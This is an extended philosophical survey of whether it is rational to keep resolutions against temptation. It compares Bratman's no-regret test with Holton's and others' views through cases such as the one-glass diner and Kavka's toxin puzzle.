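Bratman revised the theory several times. In 1999 he relied on expected regret and the practical need for stable plans. *Temptation Revisited*, published in full in 2007 and summarised in the 2005 essay, added the argument from agential authority. *Temptation and the Agent's Standpoint* (2014) combined the two ideas. There, expected regret matters because it bears on the person's present standpoint, meaning the attitudes that make up where she stands, and a person governs herself by acting from her standpoint. According to Hinchman's *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), Bratman first based the no-regret condition on a pragmatic need for stability and later on a broader account of authority.

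In the 2017 essay, written for his book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* (2018), Bratman says that his earlier attempts to show that a resolution can outrank a present evaluation are not general enough. He returns to the problem with the example of someone who resolves in the morning to have only one drink at a party. If she sticks to this at the party, she acts against her evaluation at the time, which normally counts as a failure to govern herself. If she drinks heavily, she breaks the connection between her earlier plan and her later action, and Bratman thinks that governing oneself over time requires such connections. She seems unable to govern herself whatever she does, yet resisting more drinks looks like a central example of self-government.

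Bratman concludes that she needs something besides a resolution and a ranking, and he considers several candidates. She might notice that her view at the party differs from her earlier and later views, and adjust it to match them. But at the party she thinks those views are mistaken, so it is unclear why she should want to agree with them. She might care about being steadfast or about following her plan, but Bratman worries that this would only be a concern for mental tidiness. She might not want her earlier sacrifices to have been in vain, but she may have made none, because all she has done since breakfast is decide.

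Bratman's own candidate is a concern with governing her own life over time, which she has for its own sake. Together with the morning's resolution, this concern can change her standpoint at the party, and therefore her evaluation. Suppose that at the party she would otherwise assign a value of 6 to stopping at one drink and 7 to drinking more, as the diner does at the table. If the concern adds 2 to the value of stopping, she will favour stopping by 8 to 7. If it adds only 0.5, she will still favour drinking more by 7 to 6.5. Bratman accepts that other ends can outweigh this one.

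The concern supports sticking to the resolution only if her standpoint, *with this support included*, would favour sticking to it. The extra 2 units would be enough to meet this condition in the first version but not in the second, so the concern applies only in the first. Bratman includes this condition because a person cannot govern herself over time by doing something that, at the time, her standpoint as a whole opposes.

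This changes how the theory handles policy worship. In the 1999 and 2005 versions, the diner refuses the wine although she still ranks drinking it higher. Expected regret keeps that ranking from determining what she does but does not change it. On the later account, she comes to rank refusing higher and acts on that ranking. Her resolution now affects what she has reason to do, which may look like bootstrapping again. But it gives her a reason only because she cares about something that keeping it would serve, much as a shop's closing time gives a reason to hurry only to people who want to buy something there. Someone who does not care about governing her life over time would have no such reason, and the account would not show that she is irrational to drink.

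Bratman still gives regret a role in the theory, but a different one. He compares a person who carries out a plan to people who act together, because her intentions at different times refer to one another and fit together somewhat as theirs do. When she keeps her resolution at the party, she acts "together" with the self who made it and the self who will look back on it. If she expects to regret keeping a plan, as the person who drinks the toxin does, she has no such agreement with her later self, and her concern with self-governance does not support going through with it. Bratman includes these later reflections because he thinks plans to resist temptation at least implicitly extend beyond the temptation. That seems right for the diner, who is thinking of her work when she adopts her policy. It is less clear where the plan ends for someone who has resolved never to smoke again.

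Andreou argues that, on one reading, the main case of temptation in the 2018 book either is not clearly a case of giving in to temptation or does not need a new theory. On another reading, it raises challenges that differ from the ones Bratman describes and that his solution does not directly address. The one-glass diner shows how such a dilemma could arise. The diner prefers a pattern of one-glass evenings, but tonight she prefers two glasses. These preferences are compatible, since people can approve of a general pattern and reasonably think that tonight is a good night for an exception. If her preference takes tomorrow fully into account, she may just be making a sensible exception. If she has forgotten about tomorrow, she has made an ordinary mistake, and reminding her would be enough.

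The morning figures of 8 to 4 are a partial answer to this. The diner will regret this particular evening, so the exception is not harmless, and she can know this at the table even while she values the wine more. The dilemma is more troubling for the smoker, because she may be right that no single cigarette would do her noticeable harm. She needs to limit the number of exceptions, and regret about one of them cannot help her do that if she will not feel any.

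### Regretting the right thing

Suppose the diner stops at one glass and goes home to work, but a power cut that nobody could have foreseen leaves her with nothing to do. She may well wish she had had the wine. Hinchman objects that Bratman's condition is too strong if it requires her to expect no regret about the action itself. He thinks what matters is whether she will regret it as irrational, given what she expected when she acted. Bratman's 2017 version largely meets this objection, because he now considers what she will later think of her decision given the factual beliefs she had when she made it, so the power cut does not count.

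Hinchman's 2010 counterexample is harder to deal with. In his version of the toxin puzzle, the person must intend at midnight to drink the toxin at noon, and she is due to give an important lecture that afternoon. She has just thought of a serious objection to her argument that needs her full attention. Stopping to reconsider the toxin would distract her so much that it would be worse for her than the illness, which will not begin until late that night. She therefore reasonably expects not to reconsider. If she drinks, she will not regret it, because she will have kept her mind on the lecture, but if she reconsiders and refuses to drink, she will regret having reconsidered.

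She meets both parts of the no-regret condition, but Hinchman thinks she still can't form the intention to drink, just as she couldn't in the original puzzle, though he had earlier thought she could. Her gain comes from not thinking about the toxin, and she expects drinking it only to make her ill. Her lack of regret has nothing to do with why she would drink it. Hinchman concludes that the condition should concern regret about having trusted her earlier self, an idea he develops into his own theory of intention.

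The counterexample is effective against the condition as a test of which intentions a person can form, but less so as a test for someone who has already reopened the question. If the lecturer starts thinking about the toxin at noon, she has already been distracted and only has to decide whether to make herself ill. She would regret drinking and be relieved to have refused, so the test gives the right answer, provided she separates regret about refusing from regret about reconsidering. The diner may need to do the same. If she spends twenty minutes agonising over the second glass while her friends talk, she may be sorry in the morning about the lost time, but that regret has no bearing on whether she should drink the wine.

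### Regret as evidence of a mistake

Holton thinks the no-regret condition gets something right but misdescribes it. In his course notes, he suggests that regret is a sign of a substantial mistake about what to choose and is not itself a formal mistake. On this view, if the diner expects to regret the second glass, she has evidence that it is a bad choice, presumably because it will spoil her work. She would not be irrational merely because her choice conflicted with her later attitude.

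Holton's example is Yuri, who loves two women, Tonia and Lara. Whichever woman he is with seems right to him, and he promises to stay with her, but then he sees the other and makes her the same promise. Circumstances keep bringing him back to each of them, and eventually neither woman trusts him and he does not trust himself. Holton thinks it would clearly be rational for Yuri to commit to one of them and stick to it. But Yuri may not pass Bratman's test. If he is contented by nature, he will not regret leaving either woman. If he is discontented, he will regret staying with whichever he chooses. If his feelings keep changing, he will not have a stable attitude of either kind.

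The first two versions of Yuri match the last two rows of the earlier table, where the diner is either happy whatever she did or unhappy whatever she did. With a glass of wine, it seemed acceptable to let the present preference decide. For Yuri this is disastrous, because his present preference changes with the company he is in. So keeping a resolution can be rational even when the no-regret condition isn't met, although meeting it might still be sufficient in cases like the diner's.

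Bratman's later account does better. He discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, and who cannot compare the values on each side. If he decides to stay and then changes his mind, he acts on something he values each time, but his choices are not coherent over time. A concern with governing his life over time supports keeping to his first decision. The same concern could support a contented Yuri if it matters enough to him, even though the young man's values are constant and Yuri's keep reversing. It is less helpful to the discontented Yuri, who expects to regret keeping his commitment. Bratman uses that kind of regret to rule out drinking the toxin, so he would need a way to distinguish the two cases. Holton does not face this problem, because he can say that Yuri's regret is poor evidence of which choice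 is the mistake, since Yuri would regret either one.

### When later regret is distorted

If regret is evidence, it can also mislead someone with only two options and a settled temperament. For example, a woman has resolved to work every evening and feels guilty whenever she rests. A friend invites her to a concert, and at that moment she values going more than working. She knows she will be miserable the next day if she goes and pleased with herself if she works. She passes the test, so Bratman's condition supports working. It would support working every evening for years, although a less anxious person with the same job would go to the concert and not regret it.

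Bratman can reply that the presumption in favour of her resolution applies only if she does not distrust the way she formed it, and she may realise that she made it out of fear. The condition also holds only other things being equal, and on his later account her other ends, such as friendship, can outweigh her concern to keep to her plans. If she has no such distrust and her other ends are weak, he can still say that she is instrumentally rational, given what she values, and that any criticism should be of her values. This is consistent, but it does not help a woman who suspects that her guilt is excessive and wants to know whether to go to the concert.

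Hinchman allows for such cases more directly. He thinks that people sometimes expect their future selves to regret an action unfairly, and that in those cases they can still form an intention to do it. The woman could then plan to go to the concert and discount tomorrow's guilt. But she has to judge which regrets are fair while she wants to go. The diner might say just as sincerely that her regrets about wine are unfair.

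Distortion can also make someone feel too little regret. Someone who gives up training for a marathon may soon persuade herself that running is bad for the knees. If she can predict this, she knows that she will not regret stopping, so she fails the test and her present wish to stop decides the matter. The better she is at making excuses, the less Bratman's condition supports her resolutions. Holton's version avoids this because, if she always finds an excuse, her lack of regret is no evidence that she chose well. She could instead ask what she would think if she were not trying to excuse herself, but she would then be relying on her own judgment of the reasons rather than on regret she expects to feel.

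People have to predict even undistorted regret, but Bratman's example assumes that the diner knows what she will feel. She may come close to knowing, because she can remember many such mornings. Someone tempted to leave a degree course halfway through has probably never done so before. She has to guess how she will feel in several years while she is in the mood that made her want to leave.

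## Cases on which the two criteria disagree

Bratman and Holton would both advise the diner not to drink the second glass. They disagree about her only if she reconsiders, finds that she would now rather drink it, and still stops at one. Holton thinks it is irrational to keep a resolution after deciding that it would be rational to revise it, but Bratman thinks she may be rational to keep hers if she meets the no-regret condition.

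### What the diner can still do

Suppose the diner reopens the question, concludes that the second glass is best, and drinks it. Holton would presumably say she went wrong when she began to reconsider, since she thought drinking was best when she drank. Bratman would say she went wrong in drinking, because she could tell she would regret it. If she instead remembers her work, concludes that one glass is best, and stops there, neither would criticize her for stopping.

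When she prefers the second glass and refuses it, Holton's verdict that she is irrational applies if she has decided that *revising would be rational*. A diner who accepted Bratman's test would not decide that. She would admit that she would rather have the wine tonight, but would still think it rational to stop because of how she will see things tomorrow. To call her irrational, Holton needs the standard view, on which her present preferences determine what it is rational for her to do. He seems to rely on it, since Ginet reports that he takes it to be clear, at least about the toxin puzzle below, that a person who reconsiders should follow the preferences she then has. Bratman makes an exception for someone who expects to regret following them.

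Holton disagrees most with Bratman's 1999 theory and less with his later one. The later theory allows the diner to come to rank refusing higher. If she does, she no longer acts against her present ranking when she refuses, and Holton has nothing to object to.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes a case in which keeping a resolution seems absurd, whereas the diner's case suggests that a good theory should simply help people keep theirs. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has every reason to trust, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before the time for drinking.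 She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind.

She would happily be ill for a day in return for a million dollars, so she accepts. At first she plans to form the intention, collect the money and leave the toxin alone. But if she still plans this at midnight, she does not intend to drink the toxin, and the scanner will detect this. She then thinks she may really have to drink it, which would still be worthwhile. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, and drinking cannot change that. She can see tonight that she will have no reason to drink, so she again plans not to.

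Her family suggest that she get round the problem by promising someone strict that she will drink the toxin, signing a contract that gives everything she owns to the political party she likes least if she doesn't, or hiring a hitman to kill her if she refuses. The billionaire's terms forbid all of these, along with hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to herself might help if she never released herself from such promises, but she sometimes does. She also cannot find evidence that only people who go on to drink the toxin win the money.

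Kavka thinks that intentions are dispositions to act, which people base on reasons for the act itself, and the person offered the money has no reason to drink the toxin. If intentions were commands that people give themselves, she could form the intention by giving the command at midnight. Kavka also distinguishes reasons for acting from reasons for intending. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but that reason concerns only the effects of having the intention. Similarly, a large reward for believing that it is raining would not help someone who could see a clear sky to believe it.

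Both conclusions are open to dispute. Mele (1996) examines them critically in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, and Rudy-Hiller (2019) observes in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers of action still disagree about exactly which limits on intention the puzzle reveals.

The puzzle is awkward for anyone who defends resolutions, because the woman is in much the same position as the diner. Each decides on an act in advance, expecting to prefer something else when the time comes. Each then does prefer something else, without having learned anything unexpected. Bratman had suggested that people should normally not reconsider when nothing relevant has changed, and he accepts that in a way nothing relevant has changed in the toxin case.

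Bratman's test still separates the two. Suppose the woman values the million dollars at 100 units and a day's illness at minus 10. Once she has the money, she ends up with 90 if she drinks and 100 if she doesn't. She will regret drinking and won't regret refusing, so drinking fails both parts of the test, and her preference in the afternoon keeps its normal priority. Bratman concludes that she should not drink. He also holds that she cannot rationally form the intention tonight, because she can already see that she should abandon it tomorrow, so if she is rational she doesn't get the million.

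### Why some philosophers would drink it

McClennen thinks that following a theory of rationality should not cost people a million dollars. In his version of the story, which Bratman retells, the machine also tests whether the woman has the *capacity* to carry out her plan. McClennen treats the puzzle as a coordination problem between the woman this evening, who gains by being able to drink tomorrow, and the same woman tomorrow afternoon, who would rather not drink. A resolute chooser solves it by adopting the plan and carrying it out, following a general policy that she can justify by its benefits to her. Bratman replies, as he did about habits in general, that in the afternoon it will be obvious to her that drinking is silly.

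Gauthier defends drinking in more detail in *Assure and Threaten* (1994). He assumes that a person wants her life to go as well as possible. Normally she should do whatever will make it go best from now on. But sometimes her life will go better if she can commit herself to an act that will not be best when she performs it. Gauthier thinks that she should then choose only among acts compatible with her commitment, provided that keeping it leaves her better off than if she had made no commitment. With the figures above, Bratman compares the 90 units she has if she drinks with the 100 she has if she refuses. Gauthier compares the 90 with the 0 she would have had without the commitment, so he thinks she should drink.

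He supports this with another way of winning the money. Suppose that just before midnight she could have someone strap her to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timer that will release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, it would be sensible for her to endure an uncomfortable night as well as the illness. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the uncomfortable night, so Gauthier thinks that doing so must be rational too. He finds it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

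An opponent can agree that the agent would benefit from forming the intention to drink the toxin, if she could, and still deny that she has any reason to drink it once she has been paid. Gauthier replies that rationality would then be an obstacle she has to get around to get what she wants. This consequence is uncomfortable but perhaps not absurd. Someone might offer her a million dollars to believe that two and two make five. She would be better off if she could believe it, but the belief would still not be rational.

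Gauthier's proviso makes his theory less rigid than it may seem. Suppose the woman sincerely intends to drink the toxin but the payment never arrives. Drinking would now leave her worse off than if she had never committed herself, so Gauthier would tell her not to. The proviso also seems to give sensible results for other resolutions. The diner does better by keeping her policy than she would have without one. The woman who vowed to go two days without water would do worse by keeping her vow than if she had never made it, so she may break it.

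The proviso causes trouble when a commitment involves risk. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer considers assuring her neighbour that if he helps with her harvest, she will help with his. There is an 80% chance that helping each other will be worth 8 to her and a 20% chance that it will be worth nothing, while going without help is worth 5. The assurance has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so she seems to have good reason to give it. But if she is unlucky, keeping her word leaves her with 0 instead of 5. She then has no reason to keep it, and since she knows this in advance, she cannot sincerely give an unconditional assurance. Her neighbour won't accept a conditional one, because it is worth 8 to him and working alone is worth 9.

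Gauthier answers that she can adopt a general policy of giving and keeping such assurances. The policy gains her an average of 1.4 per harvest, so she may be better off for having it even when one assurance turns out badly. But he admits that this does not cover every case. A threat might be so likely to work that making it is her best option, even though she would have to bring utter disaster on herself if it failed. By his standard she could not rationally carry out the threat, so she could not sincerely make it. He accepts that no theory of reasons can guarantee the best result as judged at every point in a person's life. This concession weakens his complaint about Bratman, since both theories sometimes keep rational people from making commitments that would benefit them.

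Gauthier, as Macintosh (2022) sets out his principles, agrees with Bratman that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational. But Bratman reasons from the irrationality of drinking the toxin to the irrationality of intending to drink it, while Gauthier starts from the benefits of intending and tries to show that drinking is rational too. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, denies that the rationality of the intention transfers to the act, whether the argument for this rests on self-interest, as Gauthier's does, or on the idea of a promise to oneself.

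### Holton's divided answer

Holton agrees with Bratman about what the woman should do if she reconsiders. According to Ginet, he thinks that her preferences in the afternoon would then clearly require her to revise, so she should not drink the toxin. He finds it harder to say whether she should reconsider, because two good habits conflict. One is to reconsider a resolution when the reasons for adopting it no longer hold, and hers no longer hold once the money is in the bank. The other is to avoid reconsidering in response to a change that one anticipated when making the resolution, and she knew at midnight that by the afternoon she would have no reason to drink.

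Ginet is unsure whether Holton thinks there is an answer. Some of Holton's remarks suggest that toxin offers are too strange and rare for anyone to have good reason to want a habit of sticking to resolutions to drink the toxin. In that case only the habit of dropping plans that have lost their purpose applies, and Holton can agree with Bratman that the woman should reconsider. But Holton also notes that people who know they lack the habit of sticking to such resolutions probably cannot form them, let alone do so rationally.

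In his course notes, Holton suggests that people's inability to form the intention to drink may just be a fact about how people are, and doesn't show that the intention would be irrational. He asks how people would raise their children in a world with many toxin cases. Parents would presumably teach them to decide to drink and then not think about it again. Children who learned this would often be ill, but they would grow up rich, unlike those who kept asking whether there was still any point in drinking.

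Suppose that a person never reopens plans that have lost their purpose, and that this habit wastes 1 unit on each of 45 such plans a year. Suppose also that each toxin offer gains her 90 units, after subtracting the harm of the illness. The habit then benefits her overall only if she gets more than one offer every two years. In fact she gets none, so the habit only wastes her time. She might do better with a narrower habit that applied only to plans she was rewarded for intending to carry out, but people are unlikely to develop one for offers that nobody makes.

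Even in the toxin-rich world, Bratman would resist the conclusion. His two-tier account doesn't cover cases in which a person can plainly see that she would gain by dropping her plan, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgment. The woman has no such reason, because she is right that drinking will only make her ill. Holton could reply that she need not see this plainly when the time comes to drink. She went through the argument last night and has learned nothing since, so she can drink without going through it again. Whether this is possible depends on how easily people can avoid a thought that takes only a moment. It is harder for her than for the smoker resisting a cigarette, who can remind herself that she is giving up for her health, because the woman has no similar reason for drinking.

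### Returning a favour

Holton thinks people already teach children something like this about promises. A child learns to treat the matter as closed once she has made a promise or knowingly led someone to rely on her. Holton suggests this may be a central moral skill.

Agreements to return a favour show the resemblance best. In Gauthier's simplest farming example, which involves no chance, a farmer's neighbour helps with her harvest because she has assured him that she will help with his. Once her crops are in, she would do best, on prudential grounds alone, to stay at home. But she got his help because she was committed to returning it, just as the woman gets the million because she is committed to drinking. If people regularly reconsidered after receiving help, neighbours would have much less reason to help each other.

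But if the farmer reconsiders, she can find a good reason to help. Her neighbour spent days in her fields because he trusted her, and he will lose his crops if she stays away. The woman with the toxin finds no such reason, since nobody is relying on her to drink it and the billionaire doesn't mind if she refuses. So the parallel supports Holton's claim that it can be valuable to keep a question closed after the benefit has arrived. It gives less support to drinking the toxin, because the farmer's obligation to her neighbour is part of what makes her right to keep the agreement.

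Holton also discusses Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take either Box A alone or both Box A and Box B. In the version in Holton's notes, Box B contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time put a million dollars in Box A last night if he expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The contents are now fixed, so taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more than taking Box A alone. Unlike the toxin puzzle, the problem involves no earlier commitment. But people could commit themselves to a policy of taking only Box A, and Holton asks, without answering, whether they would then be irrational not to reconsider it when faced with the boxes. On the pragmatic standard he applies to other habits, the answer seems to depend on how often they expected to meet such predictors.

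### Two readings of the linking principle

Bratman's argument that the woman cannot rationally intend to drink depends on the linking principle, which Holton quotes in full. It applies to someone who deliberates, rationally settles on doing something later in certain circumstances, and expects to have rational control over what she does then. She will not now suppose that in those circumstances she should rationally abandon her intention for an alternative. The condition about control presumably excludes the woman on the couch, who will have no choice in the morning.

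The principle does not specify whether the person who should abandon the intention has reconsidered it. Holton therefore distinguishes two versions and adds a principle that connects them.

- **Strong Link:** a person should not form an intention if she believes that, *were she to reconsider* it when the time comes, she should rationally revise it.
- **Weak Link:** a person should not form an intention if she believes that, when the time comes, *she should reconsider it* and revise it.
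- **Rational Reconsideration Principle:** if a person believes that she would reasonably revise an intention were she to reconsider it when the time comes, then she should reconsider it then.

Weak Link and the Rational Reconsideration Principle together imply Strong Link, so if Strong Link is false, at least one of the other two is false as well. Suppose a person is considering forming an intention and believes that she should revise it if she reconsidered it. The Rational Reconsideration Principle implies that she should reconsider it. She can work this out in advance, so she believes that she should reconsider and revise the intention. By Weak Link, she should therefore not form it, which is what Strong Link requires.

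Holton's counterexample to Strong Link concerns an officer defending a ship. Her instruments show that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc to the north-east. If she waited and calculated, she could find the attacker's exact position and respond with a single missile. But she expects further attacks that will need her attention, so she decides to launch a barrage across the whole arc at the best moment, and turns to her other duties. Holton says that she is in effect using extra missiles to save time.

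Suppose the barrage takes ten missiles, each worth 1 unit. If she stops to calculate, there is a 50% chance that she will miss another attack and lose 30 units. Firing the barrage uses up 10 units, while calculating and then firing one missile has an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 30 = 16, so she should plan the barrage. But if she did reconsider at launch and finished the calculation, she would know where the attacker was, and she should revise because nine of the ten missiles would be wasted. She knows all this when she forms her intention, so Strong Link forbids an intention that is clearly rational.

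The Rational Reconsideration Principle fails for the same reason. The officer believes that she would reasonably revise her plan if she reconsidered it, but she should not reconsider it, because she has more urgent things to do. The case is not a counterexample to Weak Link, since she does not believe that she should reconsider. Ginet finds Holton's case against Strong Link convincing, and adds that Strong Link would make it irrational to form even an ordinary resolution against temptation. Under Strong Link, a smoker could not rationally resolve to give up if she expected that thinking about it at eleven o'clock would lead her to decide in favour of a cigarette.

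Bratman has his own reason to reject Strong Link. Under his 1992 account, people may often keep plans that they would rightly have dropped if they had reviewed them. The officer differs from most of the people he had in mind only in that she foresees that a review would change her plan. In his terms, hers is a would-change/not-worth-it case, in which reconsidering would change the plan but isn't worth doing.

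The distinction also shows how Bratman and Holton disagree about Ann, who wants to stop at one beer so that she can read. The argument against her resolution combined the standard view with the linking principle. Bratman blocks it by making an exception to the standard view, so that Ann may be right to refuse the beer even after comparing it with the book. Holton can leave the standard view unchanged, because the argument needs the strong form of the linking principle. Ann would rightly change her mind if she reconsidered, but that does not count against her resolution if she should not reconsider it.

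### A shift to error

Weak Link does not by itself settle the toxin puzzle. The woman may not form the intention if she thinks that she should reconsider it in the afternoon, but Holton found it hard to decide whether she should. Ginet points out that Holton does not explain how Weak Link could permit an ordinary resolution but rule out one to drink the toxin, and offers his own explanation.

When the diner makes her resolution, she expects that she might change her mind at the table. Judging by the values and beliefs she has when she makes it, she regards that change as a mistake, which Ginet calls a "shift to error". So she can rationally hope that her habits will stop her from reconsidering. The woman with the toxin also expects to change her mind if she reconsiders. But judging by the values and beliefs she has at midnight, she thinks the change would be right, because by the time she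 reconsiders she will have the money and gain nothing by drinking. So she cannot rationally hope that her habits will stop her.

This seems to identify the most important difference between the cases without appealing to how rare toxin offers are. But earlier in his review, Ginet says that someone forming a toxin resolution should hope she has a tendency not to reconsider it, since without one she probably cannot form it. The two claims are compatible if she should want to have the tendency tonight, when it will make her rich, and want it to fail tomorrow, when it will make her ill. But someone who hopes and expects not to carry out her intention hardly seems to have the intention at all, which is the problem Kavka originally raised.

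The ship case shows that people can have good reason not to reconsider even when they would judge correctly. If the officer worked out the attacker's position, she would get it right, but she rightly hopes that she won't stop to work it out, because she has other attacks to watch for. So people can have good reason not to reopen a question if they would probably answer it wrongly, or if answering it would take too much time or attention. The woman with the toxin has neither reason, because her answer would be right and would take her a few seconds.

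Ginet's explanation and Bratman's test agree about the diner and the toxin, but Ginet's depends on what the person thinks when she makes the resolution, while Bratman's depends on what she will think when it is all over. Suppose a student resolves never to take an office job. He expects to want one in ten years, and thinks he would be wrong to. Ten years later he does want one, and he can tell that he would be glad to have taken it. He was rational by Ginet's standard to form the resolution and to hope he would never reconsider it, but by Bratman's he has no reason to keep it now, because he would not regret giving it up. Bratman's answer seems better for someone deciding whether to take the job, although it gives the student no way to protect his ideals from the person he will become.

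### Five verdicts compared

Holton and Bratman agree about the theatre tickets, since both judge ordinary intentions by the habits behind them. Bratman's test gives a less definite answer about the two-day vow. If the woman made it out of curiosity, she has probably learned most of what she wanted to know after one day. She would not regret drinking, so by Bratman's test she should drink. But someone who takes pride in endurance might be glad for years if she finished and ashamed if she gave up. The test would then favour keeping a resolution that Holton thinks she would be stubborn to keep. Bratman could still say that other things are not equal if she is endangering her health.

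The table assumes that the theatregoer has enough money with her, that the diner will feel in the morning as she expects to, and that the woman with the toxin already has her million.

| Case | Holton | Bratman |
|---|---|---|
| The theatre tickets cost more than expected | She may go in without reconsidering, if a reasonable habit leads her to | The same |
| The second glass, with the question closed | Rational to stop at one, because it is a good habit not to reconsider when only the expected desire has arisen | Rational to stop at one, because not reconsidering is often a good strategy against temptation |
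| The second glass, with the question open and the wine looking better | Irrational to stop at one if she has decided that revising would be rational. She should not have reopened the question | Rational to stop at one, because she will be glad if she does and sorry if she doesn't |
| The two-day vow, after a day without water | She should reconsider and may drink, because the vow was trivial and her thirst is justifiably strong | She should drink, unless she would later be glad to have finished and sorry to have given up |
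| The toxin | If she reconsiders, she should not drink. It is less clear whether she should reconsider, since two good habits conflict | She should not drink, because she would regret it. She could not rationally have intended to, because she could foresee this |

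## When best judgment and resolution conflict: other answers

Holton and Bratman disagree about the diner who has reconsidered the resolution, now prefers the second glass, and still stops at one. Other philosophers think both start from a mistaken assumption about how much authority a resolution has. Some hold that it has none over a person who no longer agrees with it, and others that it has more than either Holton or Bratman allows.

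### If only the present counts

Hedden holds the simplest view, that only a person's present attitudes bear on whether she is rational. On this view, the diner's policy matters at nine o'clock only if she still holds it then. If she has given it up, she can disregard it, just as she can disregard her former dislike of olives.

Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, thinks intentions bind us slightly more than this. He denies that an intention is a reason for acting, but thinks a person must act on it unless she deliberately repudiates it, which she can do without a reason. So a diner whose policy is to stop at one glass lapses if she drinks a second while still intending to stop, but not if she gives up the policy first. Broome treats means the same way. Someone who intends to poison her neighbour must intend to get some poison as long as she keeps that end, but her intention gives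 her no reason to get it.

Others doubt that intentions have any special norms. Russell (2021), in *The Myth of a State of Intending*, finds this suggestion in recent work by Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum. Russell also argues that we can explain how people coordinate with their later selves without supposing that intention is a mental state. If intentions have no special norms, no norm of stability protects the diner's policy, and she has only her ordinary reasons for drinking and for working.

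Her present judgment then seems to decide the matter, but the principle behind this, which philosophers call the enkratic requirement, does not by itself tell her to have the wine. As Messerli, Fink and Reuter (2022) formulate it in *The varying rationality of weakness of the will*, if you judge that you ought to do something, then you intend to do it. A diner who judges that she ought to drink, but intends to stop, violates this requirement. She could comply either by intending to drink or by giving up the judgment.

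Messerli and colleagues add a separate requirement not to intend one option while valuing another more highly. Bratman's diner values the second glass more tonight, but she may still think that she ought to stop. If so, drinking breaks the requirement to follow her judgment about what she ought to do, and stopping breaks the requirement about valuing. Messerli and colleagues give more weight to the judgment about what one ought to do, so on their view she is more rational if she stops. Present-attitude views therefore favour the wine only if the diner has changed her mind about what she ought to do as well as about what she would most value.

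These views have trouble with people whose preferences predictably reverse. In *The Normative Power of Resolutions*, Sun discusses a choice between $30 in a week and $50 in a month. An exponential discounter reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for every day she must wait, so her ranking never changes. A hyperbolic discounter values a reward much more highly just before she can have it, and Sun cites experiments by George Ainslie and Nick Haslam which suggest that most people discount this way. As an invented example, suppose someone divides each reward by 1 + 0.03*d*, where *d* is the number of days until she gets it.

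| When she chooses | $30 on day 7 | $50 on day 30 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 30/1.21 = 24.8 | 50/1.90 = 26.3 | $50 |
| Day 7 | 30/1 = 30.0 | 50/1.69 = 29.6 | $30 |

If she begins with a ticket for the $30, she will pay a dollar on day 0 to exchange it for a ticket for the $50, and 30 cents on day 7 to change back. She ends up with her original ticket and $1.30 less. Her attitudes fit together on each day, so a view that assesses each day separately gives no grounds for criticising her.

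A defender can reply that on day 0 she should have foreseen the reversal and kept her dollar. That is correct, but she still misses out on the $50 she would have received if she had been able to stick to her first choice.

Broome provides a harder case, which Cohen and Handfield retell. Abraham must either obey God by sacrificing Isaac or be a good father by refusing, and these values are so different that neither option is better. Abraham sets out to make the sacrifice. Halfway there, with Isaac already suspicious and the trust between them broken, he turns back. Each choice was permissible when he made it, but he would clearly have done better to refuse at the outset. Broome's requirement would have held him to his first intention only until he repudiated it, which he could do without a reason.

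### Projects instead of moments

Tenenbaum agrees that philosophers have made too much of intentions, and says in *Minimalism about Intention* that actions should have the main role in the theory of practical rationality. But he doesn't conclude that only the present counts. In *Reconsidering Intentions* (2016), he argues that the principles of instrumental rationality apply mainly to actions that extend through time, such as writing a book, and not to what a person prefers or intends at a given moment.

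Suppose the diner is writing a book and works on it in the evenings. No single evening is essential, so on Tenenbaum's approach she could presumably have a second glass tonight and still be pursuing her end. If she does this most nights for three years and has no book, she has been irrational, though it may be impossible to find an evening on which she went wrong. Andreou discusses this consequence in *Instrumental Rationality and Proceeding Acceptably Over Time*, which also covers "brute shuffling", Bratman's phrase for lurching between incompatible plans that seem equal or incomparable. Abraham would be shuffling if he changed direction every hour. Tenenbaum's approach lets us criticise his whole journey without faulting any particular turn.

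This describes the trouble with "just this once" well, and it covers the smoker for whom no single cigarette does noticeable harm. But it gives the diner little help, since she can truthfully say every night that tonight makes no difference. Tenenbaum could reply that keeping to one glass is also something she has been doing for months, and that a second glass tonight would interrupt it, even though it would not stop her writing the book. She would then need a reason to care about keeping to one glass as well as about the book, and the obvious reason is that she finds it easier to keep track of.

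In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory is too narrow, because a person can be irrational about something she intends before she has begun acting on it. For example, someone might intend to take an exam in June, know that she must register by Friday, and not intend to register. If rational requirements depend on actions already under way, it is hard to say which requirement she has violated on Thursday. Tenenbaum could count intending to take the exam as the first stage of taking it, but that would restore some of the importance he wanted to take away from intentions.

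### Resolutions as reasons

Bales and Handfield hold that resolutions provide reasons. Sun defends a view of this kind in detail. She treats resolving as a normative power, an ability to change what one has reason to do simply by an act of will. On Sun's account, a diner who resolves to have one glass gains an additional reason to stop at one. If the diner later concludes that having a second glass is best, she has left out one of her reasons or given it too little weight, so her conclusion is mistaken when she reaches it.

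Sun thinks that this, unlike habits and long-run benefits, explains why someone can be irrational at the moment he lapses. She begins with Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to quit but finds, as he approaches the table, that his resolution does not move him. He can lapse once and keep the benefits of being able to plan, provided he gets back on track, so those benefits do not explain why he is irrational when he lapses. If his resolution gave him a reason, he is irrational at that moment because he fails to respond to it.

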